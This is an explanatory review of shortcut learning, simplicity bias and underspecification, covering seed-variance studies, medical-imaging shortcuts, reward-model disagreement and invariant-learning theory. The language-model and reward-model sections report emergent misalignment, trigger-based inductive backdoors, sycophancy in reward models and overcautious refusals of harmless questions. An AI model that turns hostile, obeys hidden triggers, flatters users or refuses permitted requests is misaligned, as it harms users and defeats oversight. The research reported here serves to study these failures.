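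The size of a cue in an image also affects whether a network relies on it. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet on images of a circle and a square, with the colour of each shape serving as a cue to the label. The network relied more on whichever shape covered more pixels. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was less predictive. Both cues are the colour of a plain shape, so a preference for simpler cues can't explain the choice. In photographs of animals, the background usually covers more of the image than the animal does, which could be one reason networks use backgrounds.

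### How a shortcut suppresses another cue

A theorem in LaBonte and Muthukumar's *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) shows in detail how a shortcut can keep a network from learning another cue. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a small share λ of the inputs. Every other number is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability.

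The first number doesn't predict the label by itself, because half of the inputs that begin with 1 have the label 1 and half have the label −1. The same is true of the second number. A network must combine the two to learn the rule, whereas the third number predicts the label on its own.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the d inputs, replaces a negative sum with zero and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's score is the average of these results. All weights start small and random, and SGD trains both sets of weights on a new batch of examples at every step.

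At first, the network is almost equally unsure about every input. In a very short first phase, each unit's weight on the third number takes the same sign as its output weight, so every unit moves the score towards the shortcut's answer. The weight on the third number then grows exponentially. The weights that detect XOR can grow exponentially too, but the initial push on them is smaller by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithmic terms, where d is the number of input numbers. With 10,000 input numbers, that factor is about 100.

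In the next phase, which takes up most of the training, the shortcut actively holds XOR back. The logistic loss, a standard measure of error in classification, gives each example an influence on the weights proportional to

1 / (1 + e^γ),

where the margin γ measures how strongly the score favours the correct label. At a margin of 0 this is 0.5, and at a margin of 7 it is below 0.001. As the weight on the shortcut grows, the margin rises on every example that the shortcut gets right. These examples also contain the information needed to learn XOR, but they now have almost no influence. The exceptions still have a lot of influence, since the network gets them badly wrong, but there are very few of them.

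LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the shortcut dominates if λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. They also assume small starting weights, enough units and large batches. After about as many training steps as a network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut is right and 0% on the exceptions, although XOR would classify both groups correctly.

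Shah and colleagues had already proved a similar result for complete correlation. In their data, every label could be predicted from one coordinate using a single threshold, or from another by dividing its values into three bands. After training, the weights on the simpler, one-threshold coordinate were roughly √d times as large as those on the other, which had hardly changed from their random starting values.

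With more exceptions, the shortcut may lose its hold. Its weight stops growing when the exceptions pull against it as strongly as the remaining examples pull for it, which happens at a margin of

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ).

In a simplified version with one unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar show that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ*. Dividing the logarithm of the gap between the two weights by this rate gives the time XOR needs to catch up. The table below applies their formula to an XOR weight that starts at 0.01, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate.

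| Share of exceptions | Margin where the shortcut stops growing | Time until XOR overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 404 |

As the share of exceptions approaches zero, the time grows without limit. Simulations with 100 input numbers show the same trend, though the calculation is simplified and doesn't prove the result for a full network. With enough exceptions, some units eventually learned XOR and the network classified both kinds of input correctly, even though other units never stopped using the shortcut.

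The theorem covers only one pair of rules and a two-layer network, but it shows that training can produce the shortcut even when the network can represent a perfect solution and some examples in the data contradict the shortcut. The order in which the network learns the cues is enough to cause this.

### When is a bias towards simplicity useful?

Neural networks often have enough weights to reproduce random labels, such as the coin-flip labellings in *Task Discovery*, yet they usually do well on new images from the same source. Simplicity bias also helps to explain this, because a preference for simple functions rules out most of those that fit the training labels only by luck. But the digits in the joined images predict the held-out labels perfectly too, so the same preference doesn't prevent a network from learning a shortcut like this.

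In 2025, Teney and colleagues tested how well this preference suits different tasks. Instead of using ReLU, they searched for an activation function using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and the outer loop changed the function to improve accuracy on examples outside the training set. They measured a trained network's complexity by moving the input in a straight line between two training inputs and adding up how much the output rose and fell.

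On four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the search brought little improvement. Starting from ReLU, it produced a function very close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Teney and colleagues conclude that ReLU is close to the best choice for image classification, and suggest that researchers discovered this by trial and error on such datasets.

The result changed when the networks had to produce the class as a number, for example 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. ReLU networks became less accurate, even though the images and the information to learn were the same. New activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as rows in a spreadsheet, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new activation functions closed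 the gap. A small change in one column of a table, such as the day of the week, can completely change the right answer, whereas a small change to a photograph rarely does.

Assuming that the right solution is simple works well for some tasks and poorly for others. In their experiments on shortcut learning, Teney and colleagues found that changing the activation function could steer a network towards different image features, but this helps only if you already know which feature the network should use.

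Simplicity also doesn't fully describe the bias. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, Teney and colleagues found that networks with different activation functions could have the same measured complexity but different accuracy. What counts as simple for a network also depends on its architecture, just as it depends on a speaker's basic words in Goodman's riddle. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier ways of measuring simplicity bias relied on controlled datasets. They are therefore hard to apply to ordinary photographs, where nobody has a complete list of the cues.

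### Language models

Architecture also affects the inductive bias of language models. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained more than 6,000 small models on seven datasets of prose, code or mathematics. They tuned the activation functions on one dataset, then reused them to train new models from scratch. Only 128 numbers carried over, but they improved training on every dataset. Functions tuned on mathematics made models worse at prose and code. The models had at most 120 million parameters, and the study measured how well they predicted text, not which of two equally good solutions they learned.

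The same examples can also lead a model to different solutions depending on whether it is fine-tuned on them or given them in its prompt. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models both by fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights on example strings, and by in-context learning, which places the same strings in the prompt. They compared the inductive biases of the two methods by checking whether the model assigned high probability to the same new strings under each. The results were similar while the model had only partly learned the language, but diverged as it became more proficient.

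*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) introduced an older benchmark that examined how models choose between two rules when the prompt fits both. Each short sentence in it varied in two features, such as whether it mentioned an animal and whether it mentioned an outdoor location. The task was to answer X or Y according to one of the two features. The benchmark used six features, arranged in three pairs.

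In one experiment, each prompt contained two worked examples, one for each answer, and either feature could explain the answers. Tamkin and colleagues gave every model 720 such prompts with an instruction that named the relevant feature and 720 with an instruction that did not. Without the name, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as expected from guessing. The exception was negation, where the human participants scored 100% without being told what to look for. They evidently shared an inductive bias, which the models lacked, that made "may not" more noticeable than the proper noun in the same sentence.

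When the instruction named the feature, people made no mistakes on five of the six tasks. Only the two largest OpenAI models trained with human feedback came close. An equally large model without that training did poorly, as did smaller models that had it.

A second experiment increased the number of examples to 20, which is almost always enough to tell apart two features that vary independently. The best model, text-davinci-002, identified the right feature more reliably than the human participants. All models still did considerably worse than an ideal learner, which answers correctly as soon as the examples rule out the alternative. These models are four years old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

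Later experiments looked at fine-tuning data that fit both a narrow and a broad rule. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws in the answers. These examples fit the narrow rule of writing insecure code and the broad rule of acting against the user in general. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time. This effect disappeared when the training requests said the code was for a security class, so that equally insecure code was no longer evidence of bad intentions.

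*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn broad rules from data with no harmful content. After fine-tuning on outdated names for birds, a model answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. Another model was trained on examples showing the benevolent goals of the Terminator from the later films. When the prompt set the year to 1984, as in the first film, the model adopted the goals of that film's killer, which no training example had shown.

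In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues examined why models learn the broad rule. To make a model learn only the narrow behaviour, they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. The broad solution fitted the training data better for the same amount of change to the weights, and small disturbances to the weights damaged it less. The colour solutions of Scimeca and colleagues also withstood the largest disturbances. But a broad change of character is hardly simple in the way colour is. A language model may learn it easily because pretraining has already taught the model to imitate many kinds of people, so fine-tuning only has to select one.

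## How much does this matter in real systems?

Most of the experiments so far used data that researchers had built to contain rival cues. D'Amour and colleagues instead checked for underspecification in deep-learning pipelines of the kind people use in products and clinics.

### The retraining protocol

Researchers train one pipeline several times, changing only a detail that should not matter, usually the random seed, and then confirm that the resulting models have nearly equal held-out scores. This check can fail. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times on a dataset of paraphrases. He estimated that the runs' true accuracies had a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about 2 percentage points, so some of the models were simply worse at the task.

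Models with matching scores go on to one or more stress tests, where D'Amour and colleagues look for three signs of underspecification:

- The stress-test scores vary a lot, for example compared with the held-out scores.
- The held-out score does not predict which models do well. If it did, developers could find the better models without a stress test.
- The differences are systematic, meaning larger than luck on a limited number of test examples would produce. One way to check is to shuffle the errors among the models at random and see how often the shuffled scores vary as much as the real ones.

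Retraining with a new seed covers only a small part of the near-optimal set, so D'Amour and colleagues expect their method to underestimate the problem. They suggest that also changing the optimiser, batch size or data format would reveal many more solutions.

### Photographs

The vision study used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger image collection. On the held-out test, the ResNets averaged 75.9% accuracy (standard deviation 0.11 points) and the BiT models averaged 86.2% (standard deviation 0.09 points).

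The ImageNet-C stress test uses artificially damaged versions of the held-out photographs, here at the strongest setting. The ObjectNet stress test uses new photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
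| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNets' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated photographs as on the held-out test. If the scores on pixelated photographs follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 runs would typically be about 11 points apart. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict a model's accuracy on any of these corruptions.

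The effect on ObjectNet was smaller. For the ResNets, scores varied about twice as much on ObjectNet as on held-out photographs of the same classes, and for BiT about five times as much. Random shuffling rarely produced as much variation as was seen on ObjectNet, but it easily produced as much as was seen on the held-out test. For BiT, the held-out ranking also partly predicted the ObjectNet ranking (rank correlation 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.71).

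Two ResNets gave different answers to 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with 25% of the held-out photographs of the same classes. For BiT, the figures were 25% and 9%. Part of this increase comes from lower accuracy, since models that make more mistakes have more chances to disagree.

Jordan's experiments explain why the held-out differences look like luck. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 and split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points. A seed that does well on one set of test images is therefore almost no better than average on new images from the same source.

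Jordan also estimated how much accuracy would vary between runs if the test set were unlimited. Across 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same classes. This confirms that a shift in the inputs exposes real differences between runs. But 0.257 points is small, and it takes about 50 runs to find a pair that differs by more than a point. Jordan's result also makes it less surprising that held-out scores fail to predict stress-test scores, because the differences in held-out scores between runs are mostly noise.

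### Medical images and health records

In medicine, D'Amour and colleagues first examined a network that detects diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times from different starting weights and tested each version on a type of camera missing from the training data. They measured performance with AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above a healthy one.

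The models' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the difference in sample size (287 against 3,712) did not easily explain this (p = 0.007). Two of the models produced equally reliable probabilities on the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one. If a clinic referred every patient whose predicted risk was above a fixed threshold, the choice of seed could change who sees a specialist.

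The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions and compared their accuracy on four skin types. For three of the types, random sampling could explain the variation. For the other, type IV on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, the p-value was 0.03. Four independent comparisons would produce at least one value that low by chance about 11% of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues describe the result as exploratory.

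The health-record study used a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have a broad set of blood tests in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring often have extra, more limited tests at other times. The timing and choice of tests therefore help predict kidney injury, but they also reflect hospital routines, which differ between hospitals and change over time.

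D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, using five seeds for each of three kinds of recurrent network. Scores on held-out data ranged from 34.59 to 36.61 on a measure that combines how many cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are right. They stress-tested the models by changing the recorded time of day, and then by also removing blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and the gaps between models widened, especially with both changes. In two models that differed only in their seed, the changes reversed many alarm decisions, and most of the reversals in one model were for different patients or times than those in the other.

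A model trained without the time information had the same held-out performance as one trained with it. The labels therefore did not force the models to rely on the time information, which is good evidence that the problem was underdetermination and not structural conflict. The evidence is less clear for the selection of blood tests, because the removed results may contain information about a patient's health.

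### Language

The largest differences between seeds come from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a standard dataset for this task. They varied only the starting weights of the final classifying layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out test. On average, two models gave the same answer to 93.1% of the examples.

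In MNLI, when two sentences share most of their words, the first tends to imply the second. A model can therefore do well by counting shared words instead of working out who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues tested for this shortcut with HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which such rules often fail. For example, "The chef thanked the waiter" does not imply "The waiter thanked the chef", although the words are the same. On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

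The models failed in the same way on some sentences. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The chef was thanked by the waiter", no model scored above 4%. Across all five kinds of sentence in which shared words were misleading, the best of the 100 models scored 55%. A developer who trained 100 models and used HANS to choose the best one would still have a model that barely beat guessing on these sentences. Changing only the seed may therefore never produce the intended solution, even when it produces very different solutions.

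McCoy and colleagues suspect that training can reach many solutions that fit the labels equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that supports this. Runs that handled these sentences relatively well and runs that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low error separated by higher error.

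D'Amour and colleagues repeated the test with BERT-large and also varied the pretraining seed. They pretrained five models from scratch and fine-tuned each 20 times. The 100 fine-tuned models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI, and the rank correlation between that score and accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. The correlation was about 0.4 for accuracy on sentences with spelling mistakes, so the MNLI score was somewhat predictive there. A model's score on one stress test was usually a poor predictor of its score on another. Models that shared a pretraining seed tended to have similar scores, which suggests that pretraining partly affects which solution fine-tuning reaches.

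D'Amour and colleagues used the same design to study gender stereotypes. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are. For each of many professions, they checked whether a model rated a sentence about, for example, a doctor as closer to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They then correlated the difference between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some models to 0.7 in others, although all the models matched human similarity ratings about equally well.

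The second task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Held-out accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. In an earlier study, that correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed can affect it about as much as changing the type of model. In both tasks, the more accurate models were not clearly more stereotyped, so high accuracy did not require a strong stereotype.

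### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Experiments that vary the random seed reveal solutions a training pipeline could have learned. Case reports from radiology show what classifiers learned in practice, but they rarely make clear whether the labels also fit another solution.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. X-rays taken afterwards show the drain, so a classifier can identify many collapsed lungs by detecting it. A warning would be most useful for untreated patients, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a classifier recognised the condition much better in patients with a drain than in those without one.

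This case is probably a mixture. Where the X-ray clearly shows the collapse, a classifier can get the label right from either the lung or the drain, so the labels fit both solutions. But after treatment the lung may have expanded so much that the collapse is hard to see. If the label still records the collapse, the drain carries information that the lung no longer shows, and the conflict is structural, as it may be with ink on skin lesions.

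Pneumonia classifiers have a similar problem when they rely on which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia. Networks could identify which system an image came from, and a pneumonia model trained on the pooled data did worse at an outside hospital. This looks mainly structural, because an X-ray often leaves the diagnosis uncertain, and the hospital's pneumonia rate then helps predict it. A network that didn't use the hospital would score lower on held-out data from the same hospitals.

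DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied COVID-19 classifiers trained on positive and negative X-rays from different sources, and found that accuracy fell sharply on images from new hospitals. When every positive image comes from one source and every negative image from another, the source predicts the label perfectly, as grass and sand do for cows and camels. The task would be purely underdetermined if every infected patient had visible signs in the lungs, but some have normal X-rays. A classifier that uses only the lungs gets those wrong, so here too the shortcut of detecting the source fits the labels better.

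### Reward models

Companies train chatbots partly with reward models, which score possible answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The training data are comparisons in which a person saw two answers to the same prompt and chose one. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A for prompt x is

1 / (1 + e^(r(x, A) − r(x, B))),

where r is the reward. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same number to every answer for a prompt leaves the fit unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless when a system only compares answers to one prompt. A more serious problem arises if the preferred answers are also longer or more flattering, because the comparisons may not show which quality earned the preference.

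In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models trained on the same comparisons differ. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. The models had nearly equal held-out accuracy. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one point.

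Two reward models that are each wrong on 30% of comparisons can disagree on up to 60% of them, so equal accuracy at this level does little to ensure that they agree. Reward models also score answers unlike those in their training data, because developers use the rewards to change what the language model writes.

A reward model can be used to score several generated answers and keep the one with the highest reward. With 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining seeds chose different winners more than half the time. Reward models from other pretraining seeds also gave the winner a much lower score than the model that picked it did, which suggests that the models were not just choosing among equally good answers. Making the reward models larger did not remove this gap.

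Reinforcement learning trains the language model itself to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the reward models' scores for the language model's answers agreed less as this training continued. Agreement fell most when the penalty was weak, and was lower between reward models with different pretraining seeds than between those with the same one.

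Averaging the scores of five reward models pretrained with different seeds gave better results than using one reward model to choose among several summaries. The summary chosen by the average beat the original language model's in 90% of cases, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, so it may share the smaller models' faults, but averaging also did better when a separate language model was the judge.

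Some faults appeared in most or all of the reward models, so averaging could not remove them:

- In the dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% to about 50% for three of the five reward models and for their average.
- Summaries trained for quality became about twice as long and copied more from the original post.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

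In the dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists, so the format alone did not predict which answer was preferred. The reward models probably scored lists higher because of how they extended other patterns to unfamiliar answers. Preferred summaries, however, were slightly longer than rejected ones, so the labels did favour length somewhat. Optimisation then made summaries far longer than any in the data.

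Later work adds evidence but doesn't repeat the full experiment. *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained language models with 17 reward models, and its results agree with earlier evidence that reward models with different benchmark accuracy can work similarly well in training. Held-out accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to both similarities and differences in how reward models perform in training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that accuracy on familiar comparisons doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training.

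*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) examined three open reward models for a bias towards sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. The models had different architectures, and the largest was roughly ten times the size of the smallest, but the bias was about equally common in all three, which suggests a common cause. If the people comparing answers preferred agreeable ones, the labels themselves favour sycophancy and the conflict is structural. If the agreeable answers in the data happened to be better, the reward models may all have learned the same shortcut.

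*Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) gives a clearer example of a disputed input. Its language models, trained with a reward for harmlessness, refused innocent questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while a second reward model penalised them. The problem did not arise on a dataset of harmful requests, because refusing was the right answer. Harmless questions are therefore needed to tell whether a model has learned to avoid harm or just to refuse. However, the two reward models may differ in training data and accuracy, so the comparison doesn't isolate underdetermination as cleanly as the experiment with seeds.

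### Does a better held-out score still help?

Years of work on raising held-out accuracy have also been useful outside the benchmarks. Miller and colleagues (2021) compared many models on ordinary and shifted tests and found that the two accuracies often rise together almost in a straight line, a pattern they named "accuracy on the line". D'Amour and colleagues also acknowledge that scaling up data and models has improved accuracy on many robustness tests, and that these gains closely tracked gains in held-out accuracy.

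Their own vision results fit this pattern. BiT was about 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the held-out test and about 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet. Both differences are far larger than the variation between seeds, so a developer choosing between the two pipelines should take the one with the higher held-out score. The seed experiments compare models whose held-out scores are equal. The two findings are compatible because a score that separates good pipelines from bad ones may not help a developer choose among the models that one pipeline returns.

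The straight line has exceptions even when models differ in held-out accuracy. Miller and colleagues found a weaker relation for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) reports another exception in methods that learn to recognise sounds from a few examples. Abu Ayoub and colleagues mixed sounds such as coughing with unrelated backgrounds such as church bells, then changed the pairings. Methods with similar accuracy on matching backgrounds lost very different amounts of accuracy when the backgrounds changed, and using large pretrained audio models did not remove the problem. The researchers created these correlations, so their results do not show how common such cases are in ordinary recordings.

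Teney and colleagues argue that held-out accuracy can't be trusted to select models for new settings without further assumptions. The straight-line relationship between held-out and shifted accuracy has been observed for particular shifts, and it holds only while the improvements that raise the held-out score also help on the shifted inputs. A classifier that relies on the background could improve from 95% to 99% on cows and camels by recognising dry grass more reliably, and it would still label a cow on sand a camel.

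## Why can no automatic check on the labelled data settle the question?

A program can use labelled data to measure a model's accuracy, how confident it is, how well its predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies, and how much its answers change after retraining on half of the data. None of these can reliably identify the intended solution, because the labels would be the same if people had intended a different solution that also fits them.

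### Scores on the training distribution

Near-optimal solutions give almost the same answers on the training distribution, so any tally of those answers, such as the share of photographs classified as "cow", is almost the same too. Scores on a small subgroup, such as cows on sand, can differ far more. But nobody would single out that subgroup without already suspecting the background, and the cow and camel data contain no examples of it.

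Some scores measure properties of the model itself, such as the size of its weights or how abruptly its output changes. These can distinguish two classifiers that give the same answers on every photograph. But they rank solutions by simplicity or smoothness, and the simplest solution is the intended one on some tasks and a shortcut on others.

Suppose two clients send a company the same file of 1,000 photographs, each showing either a cow on grass, labelled 1, or a camel on sand, labelled 0. One client wants to tell the animals apart, and the other wants to map vegetation. A program that receives only the file must treat both clients alike. If it returns the animal classifier with probability p, it is right for the first client with probability p and for the second with probability at most 1 − p. Averaged over the two clients, it is right at most half the time, no better than choosing between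 the two classifiers at random.

If the labels were "cow" and "camel" instead of 1 and 0, a person would know what the first client wants. A language model could use the words too, but its knowledge of what they mean comes from outside the labelled data.

### One dataset, two causal stories

The cues never disagree in the cow and camel data, but *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) shows that the same problem arises when cues often disagree.

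Each example in Lin and colleagues' data has two cues, X1 and X2, and a label, Y, each 0 or 1. Half the examples come from each of two data-collection settings, called environments, but nothing records which environment an example came from. One cue directly causes the label, so its relation to the label is the same in both environments. The other cue's relation to the label varies. Lin and colleagues want the model to use the stable cue.

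The table gives two possible stories about how the data arose. It shows how often each cue matches the label.

| Stable cue | Environment | X1 matches | X2 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 75% | 80% |
| X1 | 2 | 75% | 90% |
| X2 | 1 | 80% | 85% |
| X2 | 2 | 70% | 85% |

Someone who knew the environments could find the stable cue by looking for the column that doesn't change. In the pooled data, X1 matches the label 75% of the time and X2 matches it 85% of the time under both stories. For any given label, whether one cue matches does not depend on whether the other does, so the probabilities multiply:

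| Which cues match the label | Calculation | Share of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.75 × 0.85 | 0.6375 |
| Only X1 | 0.75 × 0.15 | 0.1125 |
| Only X2 | 0.25 × 0.85 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.25 × 0.15 | 0.0375 |

The two labels are equally common in both stories, so these four shares determine the whole distribution. Pooled examples from the two stories would therefore look the same, even with a billion from each.

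The two stories lead to different results if the model moves to a new setting where the unstable cue matches the label only 10% of the time. If X1 is stable, a rule that follows X1 scores 75% and one that follows X2 scores 10%. If X2 is stable, the rule that follows X2 scores 85% and the one that follows X1 scores 10%. A program given only the pooled data has the same basis for choosing a rule in both stories, so whichever rule it chooses will do badly in at least one of them.

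In this example, the labels fit one rule better than the other, because following X2 gives a training accuracy 10 points higher. If X1 is the stable cue, the case is closer to structural conflict than to underdetermination. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with an exact tie. It uses graphs (networks of nodes and links, such as molecules) that each have one stable and one unstable part. The stable part matches the label 80% of the time in both environments. The unstable part matches it 90% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which also averages 80%, and swapping the two parts leaves the pooled data unchanged.

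### The theorem and its limits

Lin and colleagues prove that for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels generated by some stable and unstable cues, a different causal model generates exactly the same distribution. In that model, at least one cue that was unstable in the original is stable.

The proof swaps the roles of the cues. It relies on the fact that a joint probability can be broken down in more than one order:

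P(X1) · P(Y | X1) · P(X2 | Y, X1) = P(X2) · P(Y | X2) · P(X1 | Y, X2).

The left side describes a process that draws X1 first, then a label that depends on X1, and then X2. The right side starts from X2. To make the right side a working mechanism, Lin and colleagues draw a random number between 0 and 1 at each step and use it to pick the next value with the right frequency. In the example, the process tosses a coin for X2, sets the label to X2 if the random number is below 0.85 and to the opposite value otherwise, and then makes X1 match the label 75% of the time. If there are several stable cues, the proof swaps only one of them.

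The theorem allows any causal story that reproduces the data, however far-fetched. One such story for the cow photographs is that the annotators looked only at the ground. Anyone who had watched them work could reject it, but no one could rule it out from the photographs and labels alone. The proof also reproduces only the pooled data. Unlike the worked example, it does not construct separate environments for the new story.

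Lin and colleagues also equate the cues that a model should use with the direct causes of the label, which doesn't suit every task. For example, a diagnostic model is supposed to use the signs visible on an X-ray, but those signs are effects of the disease that the label records. The argument about the two clients doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on any assumption about causes.

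The theorem shows that a method would fail if a different explanation of the labels were true. People may have good reasons to reject that explanation, so the theorem doesn't show that a particular method will fail on a particular dataset.

### A test with two matching datasets

Lin and colleagues tested the argument on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In CMNIST, a standard dataset, the digit's shape is the stable cue and matches the label 75% of the time. They built a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which colour is the stable cue and matches the label 85% of the time. The two training sets follow the two stories above, with shape as X1 and colour as X2. In both test sets, the unstable cue matches the label only 10% of the time.

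| Method | Knows the environments? | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Ordinary training followed colour both times. So did LfF (learning from failure), which gives more weight to examples that a simpler network gets wrong. EIIL followed shape both times. Only IRM, which looks for a cue whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, switched to the right cue.

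Training accuracies were also similar across the two datasets. Ordinary training reached 86.4% on one and 86.3% on the other, LfF reached 76.7% and 76.6%, and EIIL reached 72.5% and 74.0%. A developer could not tell from these numbers which dataset was which, or that EIIL would succeed on one and fail on the other.

EIIL comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*. It tries to recover the missing environments in three steps:

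1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Divide the training examples into two groups so that the reference model's outputs relate to the labels as differently as possible in the two groups.
3. Train a new model to use only cues that relate to the labels in the same way in both groups.

If the reference model uses colour, the second step tends to put the examples where colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour is then always right in the first group and always wrong in the second. Shape matches the label in 0.6375/0.85 = 75% of the first group and 0.1125/0.15 = 75% of the second, so it looks stable, and the new model learns shape. If the reference model had used shape, colour would have looked stable instead, at 85% in both groups. EIIL in effect trains the new model not to use the cue that ordinary training would produce, whether or not that cue is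 the intended one.

Groups computed from the inputs and labels alone generally have this weakness. Any cue that is sometimes wrong looks unstable once a program separates the examples where the cue is right from those where it is wrong. Lin and colleagues prove that their method for finding stable cues also loses its guarantee if the grouping can depend on the labels in this way.

Knowing the environments is not always enough either. If every farm in the collection keeps its cows on grass, knowing which farm each example came from won't separate the animal from the background. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves for a family of simple models that the stable cue can be impossible to identify, even with unlimited data, if the other cues behave the same way in all environments. The paper also constructs cases where an exhaustive search would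 find the stable cue from a moderate number of examples, but no fast algorithm could. This second result depends on an unproven assumption about how hard a related search problem is.

### When methods without extra information work

EIIL often improves on ordinary training. On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues used it to raise worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. A method given the true groups reached 84.6%. In detecting toxic online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for the method given the groups.

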